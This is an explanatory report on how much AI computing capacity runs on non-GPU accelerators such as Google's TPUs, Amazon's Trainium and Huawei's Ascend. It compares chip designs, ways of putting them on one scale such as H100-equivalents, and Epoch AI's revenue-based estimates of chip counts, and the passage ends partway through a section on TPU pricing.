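# The Share of AI Compute Running on Non-GPU Accelerators

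## GPUs, custom chips and what counts as non-GPU

An AI accelerator is a data centre chip that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most AI computing happens on one type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip that grew out of video game hardware, and most of those GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. But Google has designed its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for over a decade. Amazon has one named Trainium, Huawei in China has Ascend, and there are several smaller families. Nobody publishes a full count of these other chips. For orientation, Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia at about 70% of the AI chip market, which leaves some 30% for everyone else, including AMD, whose chips are also GPUs. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip for one kind of job.)

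### How a GPU differs from a matrix chip

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Each layer holds a grid of numbers, its weights, and multiplies the incoming data by that grid. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions. So a layer with a 10,000 × 10,000 grid needs 100 million multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) that passes through it. Each step is simple, so a chip's speed depends on how many steps it can do at once and how fast it can fetch the numbers from memory.

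A GPU has many small, flexible processors. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 132 of them, and each can run ordinary program code on many pieces of data in parallel. The same chip can simulate weather or train a language model. Since 2017 Nvidia has also put small matrix units, called Tensor Cores, inside each processor, and these now supply most of the chip's capacity for AI work.

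A TPU has a few very large matrix units instead. In Ironwood, Google's seventh generation, each unit is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes its data on to the next cell. The grid can do 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, and it reuses each input across a whole row or column of cells, which reduces memory access. This design is less flexible, because work that does not fit the grid runs poorly and a compiler, the program that translates a model into the chip's instructions, has to plan data movement in advance. Trainium and Ascend are broadly similar, with a dedicated matrix unit in each core and smaller units beside it for everything else.

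Some chips are designed around fast memory rather than arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and has to reread its weights at each step, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. Two American startups, Groq and Cerebras, keep the weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself, whereas GPUs and TPUs rely mainly on stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the chip. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer to fit enough SRAM. Amazon adopted the approach with Trainium3SR, unveiled on 1 December 2026. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary Trainium3 processes the prompt and a new SRAM chip generates the reply. Amazon's own model Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together.

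The border between GPU and non-GPU is partly a matter of convention, since GPUs now contain matrix units and TPUs can run a fair amount of ordinary code. The border is sharper in software. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, which Meta created in 2016 with Nvidia's chips in mind, and moving a model to other chips has usually meant rewriting parts of it. Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*, reports that Google and Amazon both released versions of PyTorch for their own chips in the same week of October 2026. Switching does seem to be getting easier. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes how Reactor, a startup, got a model running on Trainium within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.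 A very large user can spread the cost of rewriting over hundreds of thousands of chips, which helps explain why non-GPU accelerators are concentrated among so few users.

### Who designs, makes and uses each family

Like most chip designers, Nvidia and AMD don't own factories. They design their GPUs, have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them, and sell them to any cloud company, AI developer or government that can pay, subject to export rules. The industry calls chips sold this way "merchant chips".

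TSMC also makes the accelerators of the hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Another company often acts as an intermediary between the chip's designer and TSMC. Google develops the TPU with the American chip firm Broadcom, and also works with Taiwan's MediaTek on Ironwood. Broadcom does similar work for Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company ByteDance, among others, and calls all these products XPUs. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, presented an eighth TPU generation with one chip for training (TPU 8t) and another for inference, the running of finished models (TPU 8i).

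Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli design house it bought in 2015, with the American firm Marvell as a partner on Trainium. Trainium now handles both training and inference, while an older line, Inferentia, is for inference only. Amazon rents out these chips through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia mostly run their owners' own services. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta uses hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's first Maia never ran production AI services at scale, and the company began serving OpenAI's models and its own Copilot assistant on Maia chips only in January 2026, with Maia 200.

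Huawei designs the Ascend chips. US export controls bar it from using TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, to make them. It sells to Chinese telecom operators, cloud companies and AI developers, and rents out capacity in its own cloud. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sells to the same market. Cerebras sells complete systems and also rents out capacity on systems it owns.

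None of the hyperscalers has given up GPUs. AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, chief executive Matt Garman said in a speech excerpted in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy "millions" of Nvidia chips. A data centre's owner therefore does not reliably indicate which chips it contains. Even a single cluster may soon contain both kinds, because Amazon is building Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, which lets Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs share one system.

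### Three fractions that are easy to confuse

Press reports about Nvidia's rivals use at least three different fractions, often without saying which. The non-Nvidia share is the fraction of all AI computing capacity on chips from other suppliers. The non-GPU share is the fraction on accelerators that are not GPUs, whoever sells them. The hyperscaler custom share includes only the non-GPU chips that hyperscalers have designed for themselves.

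It helps to write them out. Divide total capacity T into Nvidia's GPUs (N), any non-GPU chips Nvidia sells (X), AMD's GPUs (A), hyperscalers' custom chips (H) and all other non-GPU accelerators (O), with every chip on a common scale such as H100-equivalents. Then:

- non-Nvidia share = (A + H + O) / T
- non-GPU share = (X + H + O) / T
- hyperscaler custom share = H / T

The hyperscaler custom share can never exceed the non-Nvidia share or the non-GPU share. The non-Nvidia share minus the non-GPU share is (A − X) / T, so the non-Nvidia share is larger as long as AMD's GPUs provide more compute than Nvidia's non-GPU chips.

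| Chip | Non-Nvidia? | Non-GPU? | Hyperscaler custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | No | No | No |
| AMD Instinct | Yes | No | No |
| Groq's design, when Nvidia sells it | No | Yes | No |
| TPU, Trainium, Inferentia, MTIA, Maia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascend, Cambricon, Cerebras | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's chip with Broadcom | Yes | Yes | No |

AMD's Instinct line is the clearest reason to separate the non-Nvidia share from the non-GPU share. Instinct chips are GPUs, so if AMD doubled its sales of them and nothing else changed, the non-Nvidia share would rise and the non-GPU share would fall, because total compute would grow while non-GPU compute stayed the same.

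Huawei's Ascend chips do not fit into either "GPUs" or "custom chips". They are not GPUs, but Huawei sells them to many buyers, much as Nvidia sells its products. A count of hyperscaler chips omits Ascend, and with it most of China's non-GPU capacity.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder and much of its senior staff. The deal was effectively an acquisition, although Groq continued as a company. Any chips Nvidia sells based on Groq's design belong in the non-GPU share but not the non-Nvidia share, so Nvidia's accelerator revenue can't all be treated as GPU revenue.

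It is debatable whether Meta's MTIA chips should count at all. Most of them run recommendation models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, not the large language models that people usually have in mind when they talk about AI compute. They still fit the definition of an accelerator, and excluding them consistently would be hard because Google and Meta also run recommendation models on TPUs and GPUs. Google's Ironwood TPU even has four special cores for the table lookups that such models need. It is reasonable to count MTIA in the world total but leave it out when estimating how much capacity could train a frontier model. Published totals mostly omit it. The main public database, *AI Chip Sales* from the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

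"Custom" chips include more than "hyperscaler custom" chips. For example, OpenAI, which is a model developer and not a hyperscaler, agreed with Broadcom in October 2025 on 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs. The simplest rule is to classify a chip by its design, not its owner, so a TPU that Google sells to another company still counts as custom.

### Selling, renting and keeping

Chip designers can sell their chips, rent them out by the hour or keep them for their own work, and each choice shows up differently in their accounts.

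Chip sales leave the clearest record. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and journalists and analysts learn roughly what its chips cost, so dividing revenue by price gives an approximate count. Nvidia has also disclosed shipments for its last two big generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Epoch AI is therefore more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in any others.

Renting out chips spreads the income over years and mixes it with payment for electricity, buildings and software. Google's list price for Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, was $2.70 per chip-hour in May 2026. A chip rented around the clock at that price would bring in about $23,700 a year. But large customers negotiate discounts, chips sit idle, and Google does not report its rental income by chip, so its total rental income does not show how many chips it has.

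A chip that its designer keeps has no selling price. The designer's payment for it appears in the revenue of a supplier such as Broadcom, combined with revenue from other customers, and again in the designer's own capital spending. Alphabet's capital spending was $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said on the company's earnings call that about 60% of the investment in technical infrastructure went to servers, but she did not split that figure between TPUs and GPUs.

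Estimators still have to put a price on these chips. For the TPU, Epoch AI uses an estimate of what Google pays Broadcom and its other suppliers. For an Nvidia GPU, it uses what the customer pays, which includes Nvidia's profit. Both are the cost to the final user, so the comparison is fair as long as Google is the only direct buyer of TPUs. Once others buy them, the same chip has two prices, and Epoch AI plans to average the price over all buyers.

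Amazon's figures give a rough idea of how much chip revenue depends on the sales channel. Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's custom chip business had passed $25 billion a year in revenue by the summer of 2026. Earlier that year, chief executive Andy Jassy estimated that the business would make about $50 billion a year if Amazon sold its chips, including to AWS. Both numbers include Graviton, an ordinary server processor, so neither measures accelerators alone. Google discloses even less. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, claims that its TPU business is more than twice the size of the next hyperscaler's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because neither company has published a chip count.

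### Outside sales begin

Google began selling its TPUs in 2026, having previously only used them itself and rented them out. Pichai announced in April that a select group of customers would get TPUs in their own data centres, and the first deliveries followed in the second quarter, to buyers Google did not name. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself or for rental, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Ashkenazi expected only a small part of the revenue from the existing agreements to arrive in 2026 and the "vast majority" in 2027.

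By October Kurian was more bullish, calling TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to his unit's revenue growth and citing more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Kurian did not say how many of these customers buy TPUs and how many rent them. Google has also agreed to supply TPU systems through Oracle and the infrastructure provider Crux AI. Oracle will be the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer TPUs, with deployment from 2027, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *谷歌，盘后暴跌* (2026).

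These sales will make TPUs only somewhat easier to count. Google sells whole systems with networking and software, so dividing revenue by a chip price will overstate the number of chips. And if Oracle buys systems and rents them out, Google and Oracle will both earn revenue from the same TPUs.

Amazon is about a year and a half behind. In the summer of 2026, Jassy first raised the possibility of selling Trainium chips to data centres that Amazon does not operate, and he confirmed the plan in October. Shipments should start in late 2027, at first as ready-to-use systems. Amazon's engineers are now testing the chips in buildings that AWS did not build and with other makers' network equipment. For now, Amazon either rents out the Trainium chips in use or keeps them for itself.

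Selling a chip directly may bring in money sooner, but renting it out can earn more over five or six years (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace*, 2026). Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, still think Amazon has a strong case for selling, because the established sellers' large markups leave plenty of room to undercut them. Supply could be the tighter limit. Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips, told Bloomberg that the main challenge for Trainium4 will be getting enough capacity from TSMC, where Amazon has to compete with Nvidia and Google.

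## Putting different chips on one scale

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing capacity. Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, can do about 34 times as many operations per second as Cambricon's Siyuan 590, yet each counts as one chip. Companies also count chips differently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million if each package counts as one GPU, as is usual. Google's Ironwood also contains two pieces of silicon, which software treats as two devices, but Google counts them as one chip.

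### The H100-equivalent

The usual solution is to express every chip's capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) of a group of identical chips as:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H100's peak dense 8-bit rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second. "Peak" is the rate with every multiplier busy on every clock cycle, which real programs don't reach. "8-bit" means each number takes eight binary digits, enough for 256 different values. "Dense" excludes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by weights that are zero. Few large models use sparsity, but Nvidia often prints the sparse rate, which is usually double the dense one.

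Four examples:

- TPU v7 (Ironwood): 4,614 ÷ 1,979 = 2.33
- Trainium2: 1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.66
- GB200, per GPU: 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53
- Siyuan 590: 512 ÷ 1,979 = 0.26

A million TPU v7s amount to 2.3 million H100e, while it takes about 1.5 million Trainium2s to make one million H100e. The manufacturers publish the TPU and Trainium rates in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Nvidia's listed rate for the GB200, 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, is the sparse rate for a "superchip" that holds two GPUs. Halving it once for the two GPUs and again for sparsity gives 5,000 per GPU. Skipping both steps would count each superchip as a single GPU worth 10 H100e, four times too many.

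The Siyuan 590 figure is the least certain of the four. Cambricon publishes little, so Epoch AI took the 512 trillion from a press article. Other reports give 345 trillion operations at 16 bits, which would make the chip equivalent to 0.35 of an H100 on that measure.

The table gives dense rates in trillions of operations per second. "None" means the chip has no native support for the format, and a dash marks a missing figure.

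| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 1.0 | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 186 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 | 278 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 8.8 | 288 | 19.2 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 918 | None | 0.46 | 95 | 2.8 |
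| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 1,836 | None | 0.93 | 32 | 1.6 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | None | 2.3 | 192 | 7.4 |
| TPU 8t | – | about 6,300 | 12,600 | about 3.2 | 216 | 6.5 |
| TPU 8i | – | 5,050 or 10,100 | 10,100 | 2.6 or 5.1 | 288 | 8.6 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | None | 0.66 | 96 | 2.9 |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 1.3 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Maia 200 | – | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 216 | 7.0 |
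| MTIA 400 | – | 6,000 | 18,000 | 3.0 | 288 | 9.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | about 1,600 | None | 0.8 | 128 | – |

A few of these entries are inferences. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for the Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit rate. For the eighth TPU generation, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only 4-bit rates. It also says that 4-bit numbers double the throughput of the 8t's matrix units, which implies about 6,300 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

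heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* puts a group of 1,152 8i chips at 11.6 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 10,100 trillion per chip, which is the same as Google's 4-bit figure. Either the 8i gains no speed from 4-bit numbers, or one of the sources has mislabelled the format, and the chip's H100e depends on which is true. The difference will matter more once the chip is common. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both the 8t and the 8i as "Coming soon" for cloud customers.

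### The same deliveries in chips, compute, dollars and power

The TPU's share can differ several-fold depending on the unit, as the deliveries of 2025 show. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs that year, based on the accounts of Google's supplier, Broadcom. Nvidia took in about $144 billion from AI computing between November 2024 and October 2025, the period that matches Broadcom's financial year, which ended on 2 November 2025.

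Epoch AI's prices and revenue splits imply that this money bought roughly 4.4 million Nvidia GPUs. About 2.5 million were Blackwells, 1.2 million were H100s or their successor the H200, and 0.7 million were H20s, a much weaker model made for China.

The split between generations is less certain for the TPUs. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes v6e as the dominant TPU from early 2025, with v7 taking over from the third quarter. Epoch AI also assumes steady production of v5p. If Google spent half of $12.5 billion on v6e at $4,100 each, a quarter on v5p at $6,000 and a quarter on v7 at $12,000, it got 1.5 million v6e, 0.5 million v5p and 0.26 million v7 chips.

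| Measure | Google TPUs | Nvidia GPUs | TPU share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.3 million | 4.4 million | 34% |
| Peak 8-bit compute | 2.3 million H100e | 7.7 million H100e | 23% |
| Maximum chip power | 0.8–1.3 GW | 4.4 GW | 15–23% |
| Spending on chips | $12.5 billion | $144 billion | 8% |

Epoch AI estimates that 2025 deliveries also included about 1.1 million Trainium2s (0.7 million H100e) and 0.8 million Ascends (0.5 million H100e). Including them lowers the TPU share to about 27% by count and 20% by compute, and the smaller volumes of AMD and Cambricon chips lower both a little further. With all of these included, the total is about 11 million H100e, consistent with Epoch AI's statement that the designers it covers sold over 10 million in 2025.

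TPUs made up about a fifth of the added compute but well under a tenth of the chip spending, because Google pays far less per H100-equivalent than Nvidia's customers do. Market shares based on revenue likewise make custom chips look like a much smaller source of computing capacity than they are.

The share by count is especially sensitive to which TPUs Google bought. If Google had spent the whole $12.5 billion on v6e, it would have received 3.0 million chips, compared with only 1.0 million if it had spent it all on v7. In H100e, the two totals are much closer, at 2.8 million and 2.4 million. A larger v5p share would noticeably lower the compute total, though, because the v5p offers so little 8-bit arithmetic for its price.

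Power is also hard to compare, because Google does not publish power ratings for its TPUs. Epoch AI uses each chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. The whole data centre draws about twice as much. Nvidia publishes ratings of about 1,200 watts for each GPU in a GB200 and 1,400 for each in a GB300. For the TPU v7, XPU.pub infers about 1,000 watts from Google's statement that 9,216 of them need nearly 10 megawatts. That may be too high if the 10 megawatts include other equipment. The slides *Google TPUs Series* put the v7 at about 600 watts. The range in the table uses both figures and assumes 300–500 watts for older TPUs. On these numbers, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs deliver roughly similar peak compute per watt, so the shares by power and by compute are close.

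### Does it matter that the unit is 8-bit?

Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, so a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. It adds that the choice rarely affects the comparison between chips, since nearly all of them speed up by the same factor when the numbers are shorter.

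That was true of the chips delivered in 2025. The TPU share in the comparison with Nvidia is again 23% when measured at 16 bits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing clusters, uses 16-bit rates, and its figures should be broadly comparable with H100e figures for chips of that period.

Newer designs gain more speed at 8 bits than at 16. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 GPU at 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8 bits and no faster at 16. In a data centre with equal numbers of Rubins and TPU v7s, the TPUs would provide 37% of the compute at 16 bits, 21% at 8 bits and 12% at 4 bits. As Rubin becomes more common, the TPU share of compute will be lower when measured at 8 bits than at 16.

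"8-bit" is also ambiguous, because there are two main kinds of 8-bit number. INT8 stores evenly spaced whole numbers. FP8 is a floating-point format, which covers a wider range by spacing large values further apart and is easier to use in training. Epoch AI accepts either and uses the higher of a chip's two rates, which makes a large difference to the figures for some chips.

StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* gives the INT8 rate of Google's v6e as 1,836 trillion operations per second. Google Cloud's table lists only 918 for FP8, the same as the 16-bit rate, because Ironwood was the first TPU with real FP8 support. Counting only FP8 would cut the v6e from 0.93 H100e to 0.46 and the TPU share of 2025 deliveries from 23% to 16%.

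Nvidia's GB300 has the opposite problem. Nvidia lists 24,000 trillion INT8 operations per second for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 330 trillion each, which is one-fifteenth of their dense FP8 rate. Counting only INT8 would raise the TPU share to 29%. Taking the better of the two formats is a sensible compromise because developers normally pick whichever one their chips run well, but it overstates older TPUs' capacity for training.

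Trainium3's rating of 1.3 H100e is based on its peak 8-bit rate, which it reaches only with MXFP8, a format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. AWS documentation shows that the chip's matrix unit takes in four times as many MXFP8 values per cycle as values in other dense formats, so a model in ordinary FP8 would run at about a quarter of the peak rate.

Chips differ even more at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but that is often enough for a model's weights when each block of them has its own scaling factor. Blackwell, Rubin, Maia 200, MTIA 400 and TPU 8t all do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit. Trainium3 supports 4-bit numbers but processes them no faster than 8-bit ones. The H100, TPU v7 and Trainium2 have no native 4-bit arithmetic. They can store weights in 4 bits to save memory, but must convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

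If each of the 2025 chips ran 4-bit models at its fastest available rate, the TPU share would fall to 12%, about half its 8-bit value. Much of the drop comes from the GB300, which has the same H100e value as the GB200. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 or 16 bits, and that its gains are in 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

There are good reasons not to switch to a 4-bit measure yet. The H100 would be an awkward reference chip because it has no 4-bit rate. A 4-bit measure would also exaggerate what the newest chips can do, because part of the work still needs longer numbers. Google's engineers made this point about the TPU 8t in a talk covered by ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), saying that not every function can use 4-bit numbers, so the chip must also handle mixed precision well. Published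 4-bit rates also need checking. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin inference, but that is the sparse rate, and the dense rate is 35,000 trillion.

Another possible unit is total processing performance, which the United States uses in its export rules. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of those operations, so an H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits. This puts different formats on one scale, but an analyst must still choose which format to use for a chip like Rubin, which scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8.

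### What peak arithmetic leaves out

The H100e does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Both count as 1.0 H100e, although the H200 can hold a much larger model and read it faster.

Google's TPU v6e counts for twice as many H100e as its v5p. But the v5p has three times the v6e's memory and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth, and Google pays about $6,000 for a v5p, against $4,100 for a v6e. Google evidently values something in the v5p that H100e doesn't measure.

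Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. If the weights take up 100 GB, a chip with 8 TB/s of bandwidth can read them at most 80 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Serving many users at once produces more tokens per read, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. Google designed its eighth-generation TPUs around the different needs of training and inference. The 8t, for training, can do 4-bit arithmetic a quarter faster than the 8i, which is for inference and has a third more memory and bandwidth.

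TPUs made up 23% of the 2025 deliveries by peak 8-bit compute but about 17% by memory bandwidth. Their share of useful capacity for inference may be closer to 17%. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is more often the limit.

The H100e also omits networking. A large model has to run on many chips at once, and they spend part of their time exchanging results. Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 GPUs through its fastest connections, at 1.8 TB/s per GPU. Ironwood's links are slower, at 1.2 TB/s per chip, but they join up to 9,216 chips. The v6e's direct links join only up to 256. The better arrangement depends on the model and how its developers divide it between chips, so no single correction factor would suit every job.

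All of these affect utilisation, the fraction of peak arithmetic that a chip achieves in practice. A gap in utilisation between chip types would change the non-GPU share of the work done. If s is the non-GPU share of peak compute and r is the utilisation of non-GPU chips divided by that of GPUs, the share of work done is:

s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

If utilisation is equal, r is 1 and the share stays at s. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs reach roughly 90% utilisation on the main type of language model, against 70–80% for GPUs. Both levels look high, but only their ratio enters the formula. With GPUs at 75%, r is 1.2, which would raise a 20% share to 23%. If the non-GPU chips did worse and r were 0.8, the share would fall to 17%. The number format has a larger effect than either of these gaps. Switching to 4-bit arithmetic cuts the TPU share of the 2025 deliveries from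 23% to 12%, and TPU utilisation would have to be less than half that of GPUs to cause the same drop.

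## Estimating chip numbers from revenue: Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs

For years, analysts have estimated the number of Nvidia GPUs from Nvidia's financial accounts and the number of TPUs from Broadcom's. In *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that Broadcom would be the only company besides Nvidia to earn at least $1 billion that year from chips that run large language models. Epoch AI has since turned the approach into a model with public code.

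### From dollars to chips

For each quarter and each generation of chip, the calculation is:

number of chips = R × a × c × g ÷ p

R is the supplier's reported AI revenue, a is the share of it that comes from accelerators rather than network switches or software, and c is the share of accelerator revenue that comes from a given customer. Of that customer's spending, g is the share that goes to one generation of chip, and p is that generation's average price. Adding the chip counts for every generation gives the total number of chips, and multiplying each count by the chip's H100e rating before adding gives total compute.

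Nvidia is the simpler case, because all its customers count and c is 1. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, then its newest generation. At Epoch AI's central price of about $37,000 per GPU, that revenue corresponds to roughly 300,000 GPUs.

Usually only R is known exactly. Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty in the other inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the answer thousands of times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input from a plausible range. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound the 90% interval. Prices follow a log-normal distribution, so a price more than 1.2 times the central value is as likely as one less than the central value divided by 1.2.

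Simulation gives a narrower range than combining the worst cases would, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. But the interval still depends on the accuracy of the input ranges, and more runs will not correct a price range that Epoch AI has misjudged.

### Testing the method on Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion in fiscal year 2023, which ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. It was another $111.0 billion from February to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this revenue came from hardware and divides it among chip generations using Nvidia's comments to investors.

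Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish them and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI uses $27,000–35,000 for the H100 and H200 (the Hopper generation) in 2023, falling to $22,000–30,000 by 2025. It uses $10,000–15,000 for the H20 in 2024, $33,000–42,000 for a GPU in a GB200 system, and $38,000–49,000 for one in a GB300 system.

These ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. In one breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server is priced 38% above its GPUs alone. If Nvidia sold every GPU that way, dividing revenue by the price of a bare GPU would greatly overcount the GPUs. But a 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own servers brought in about 20% of its data centre revenue, which implies that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of that revenue.

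Huang's statement in late 2025 allows a check. He gave totals for both generations through October 2025, excluding China.

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The Hopper result is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI uses higher figures than Nvidia for both revenue and average price, and the differences nearly cancel out in the chip count. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion to Hopper and assumes an average price near $30,000. Both of Huang's numbers are round, which may explain some of the gap. Sales of servers and of the L40, a cheaper GPU that Epoch AI does not model separately, could explain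 some more.

The test was not fully independent either. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. That was reasonable given the new evidence, but the Hopper count now partly reflects the Nvidia figure it is tested against.

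Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it was 15% too low. Rounding can't explain the gap, because Huang's figure was 6 million pieces of silicon and Epoch AI's estimate, in the same unit, would be about 5 million. Some Blackwell revenue may have been counted as Hopper revenue. Moving about $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell, enough to lower the Hopper estimate to 4 million, would add about 220,000 Blackwells and close about half the gap.

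Lower prices could explain the rest. Epoch AI treats all Blackwells as parts of GB200 and GB300 systems, though Nvidia also sells them separately for less. Epoch's quarterly estimates imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue at an average of $39,000 per GPU. If the same revenue came from 3 million GPUs, the average would be $33,000, the bottom of the GB200 price range.

In Epoch AI's quarterly table, the 90% intervals for Blackwell run from about 15% below the central estimate to 18% above it. Nvidia's figure is 18% above the central estimate, at the upper edge of the interval. This single result is weak evidence that intervals of this kind may be a little too narrow.

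An error of this size in the Nvidia count has little effect on the TPU share. Adding half a million Blackwells to the 2025 deliveries would lower the TPU share of the two companies' combined compute from 23% to 21%. The TPU count is a bigger source of error, because estimating it takes two more steps and Google has never published a total to check it against.

### How much Google spends on TPUs

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year. This included XPUs and networking chips, but Broadcom's executives said XPUs made up 65–70%, or $8–8.5 billion. Broadcom had two main XPU customers that year, Google and Meta. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

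In 2025, Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion. An XPU share of 65%, which Statement Dog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earnings call, confirms for the third quarter, gives about $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's part of this in three ways:

- Google's capital spending rose by about 75% between 2024 and 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion.
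- Estimates that Google accounts for about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue give around $12 billion.
- Other analysts' models give $11–13 billion.

The agreement is reassuring, though the second and third may not be independent of each other. It also helps that Google accounted for nine-tenths of the revenue, because a large error in the estimate for the other buyers would cause only a small error in the estimate for Google.

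### What a TPU costs

To estimate the price, Epoch AI first works out what Broadcom pays to have each TPU made. This cost, the bill of materials, covers the logic silicon, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as circuit boards, power components and testing. The cost of the silicon depends on the price of a wafer, how many chips fit on it and how many of those work.

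The next step is to add Broadcom's gross margin, the fraction of the selling price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

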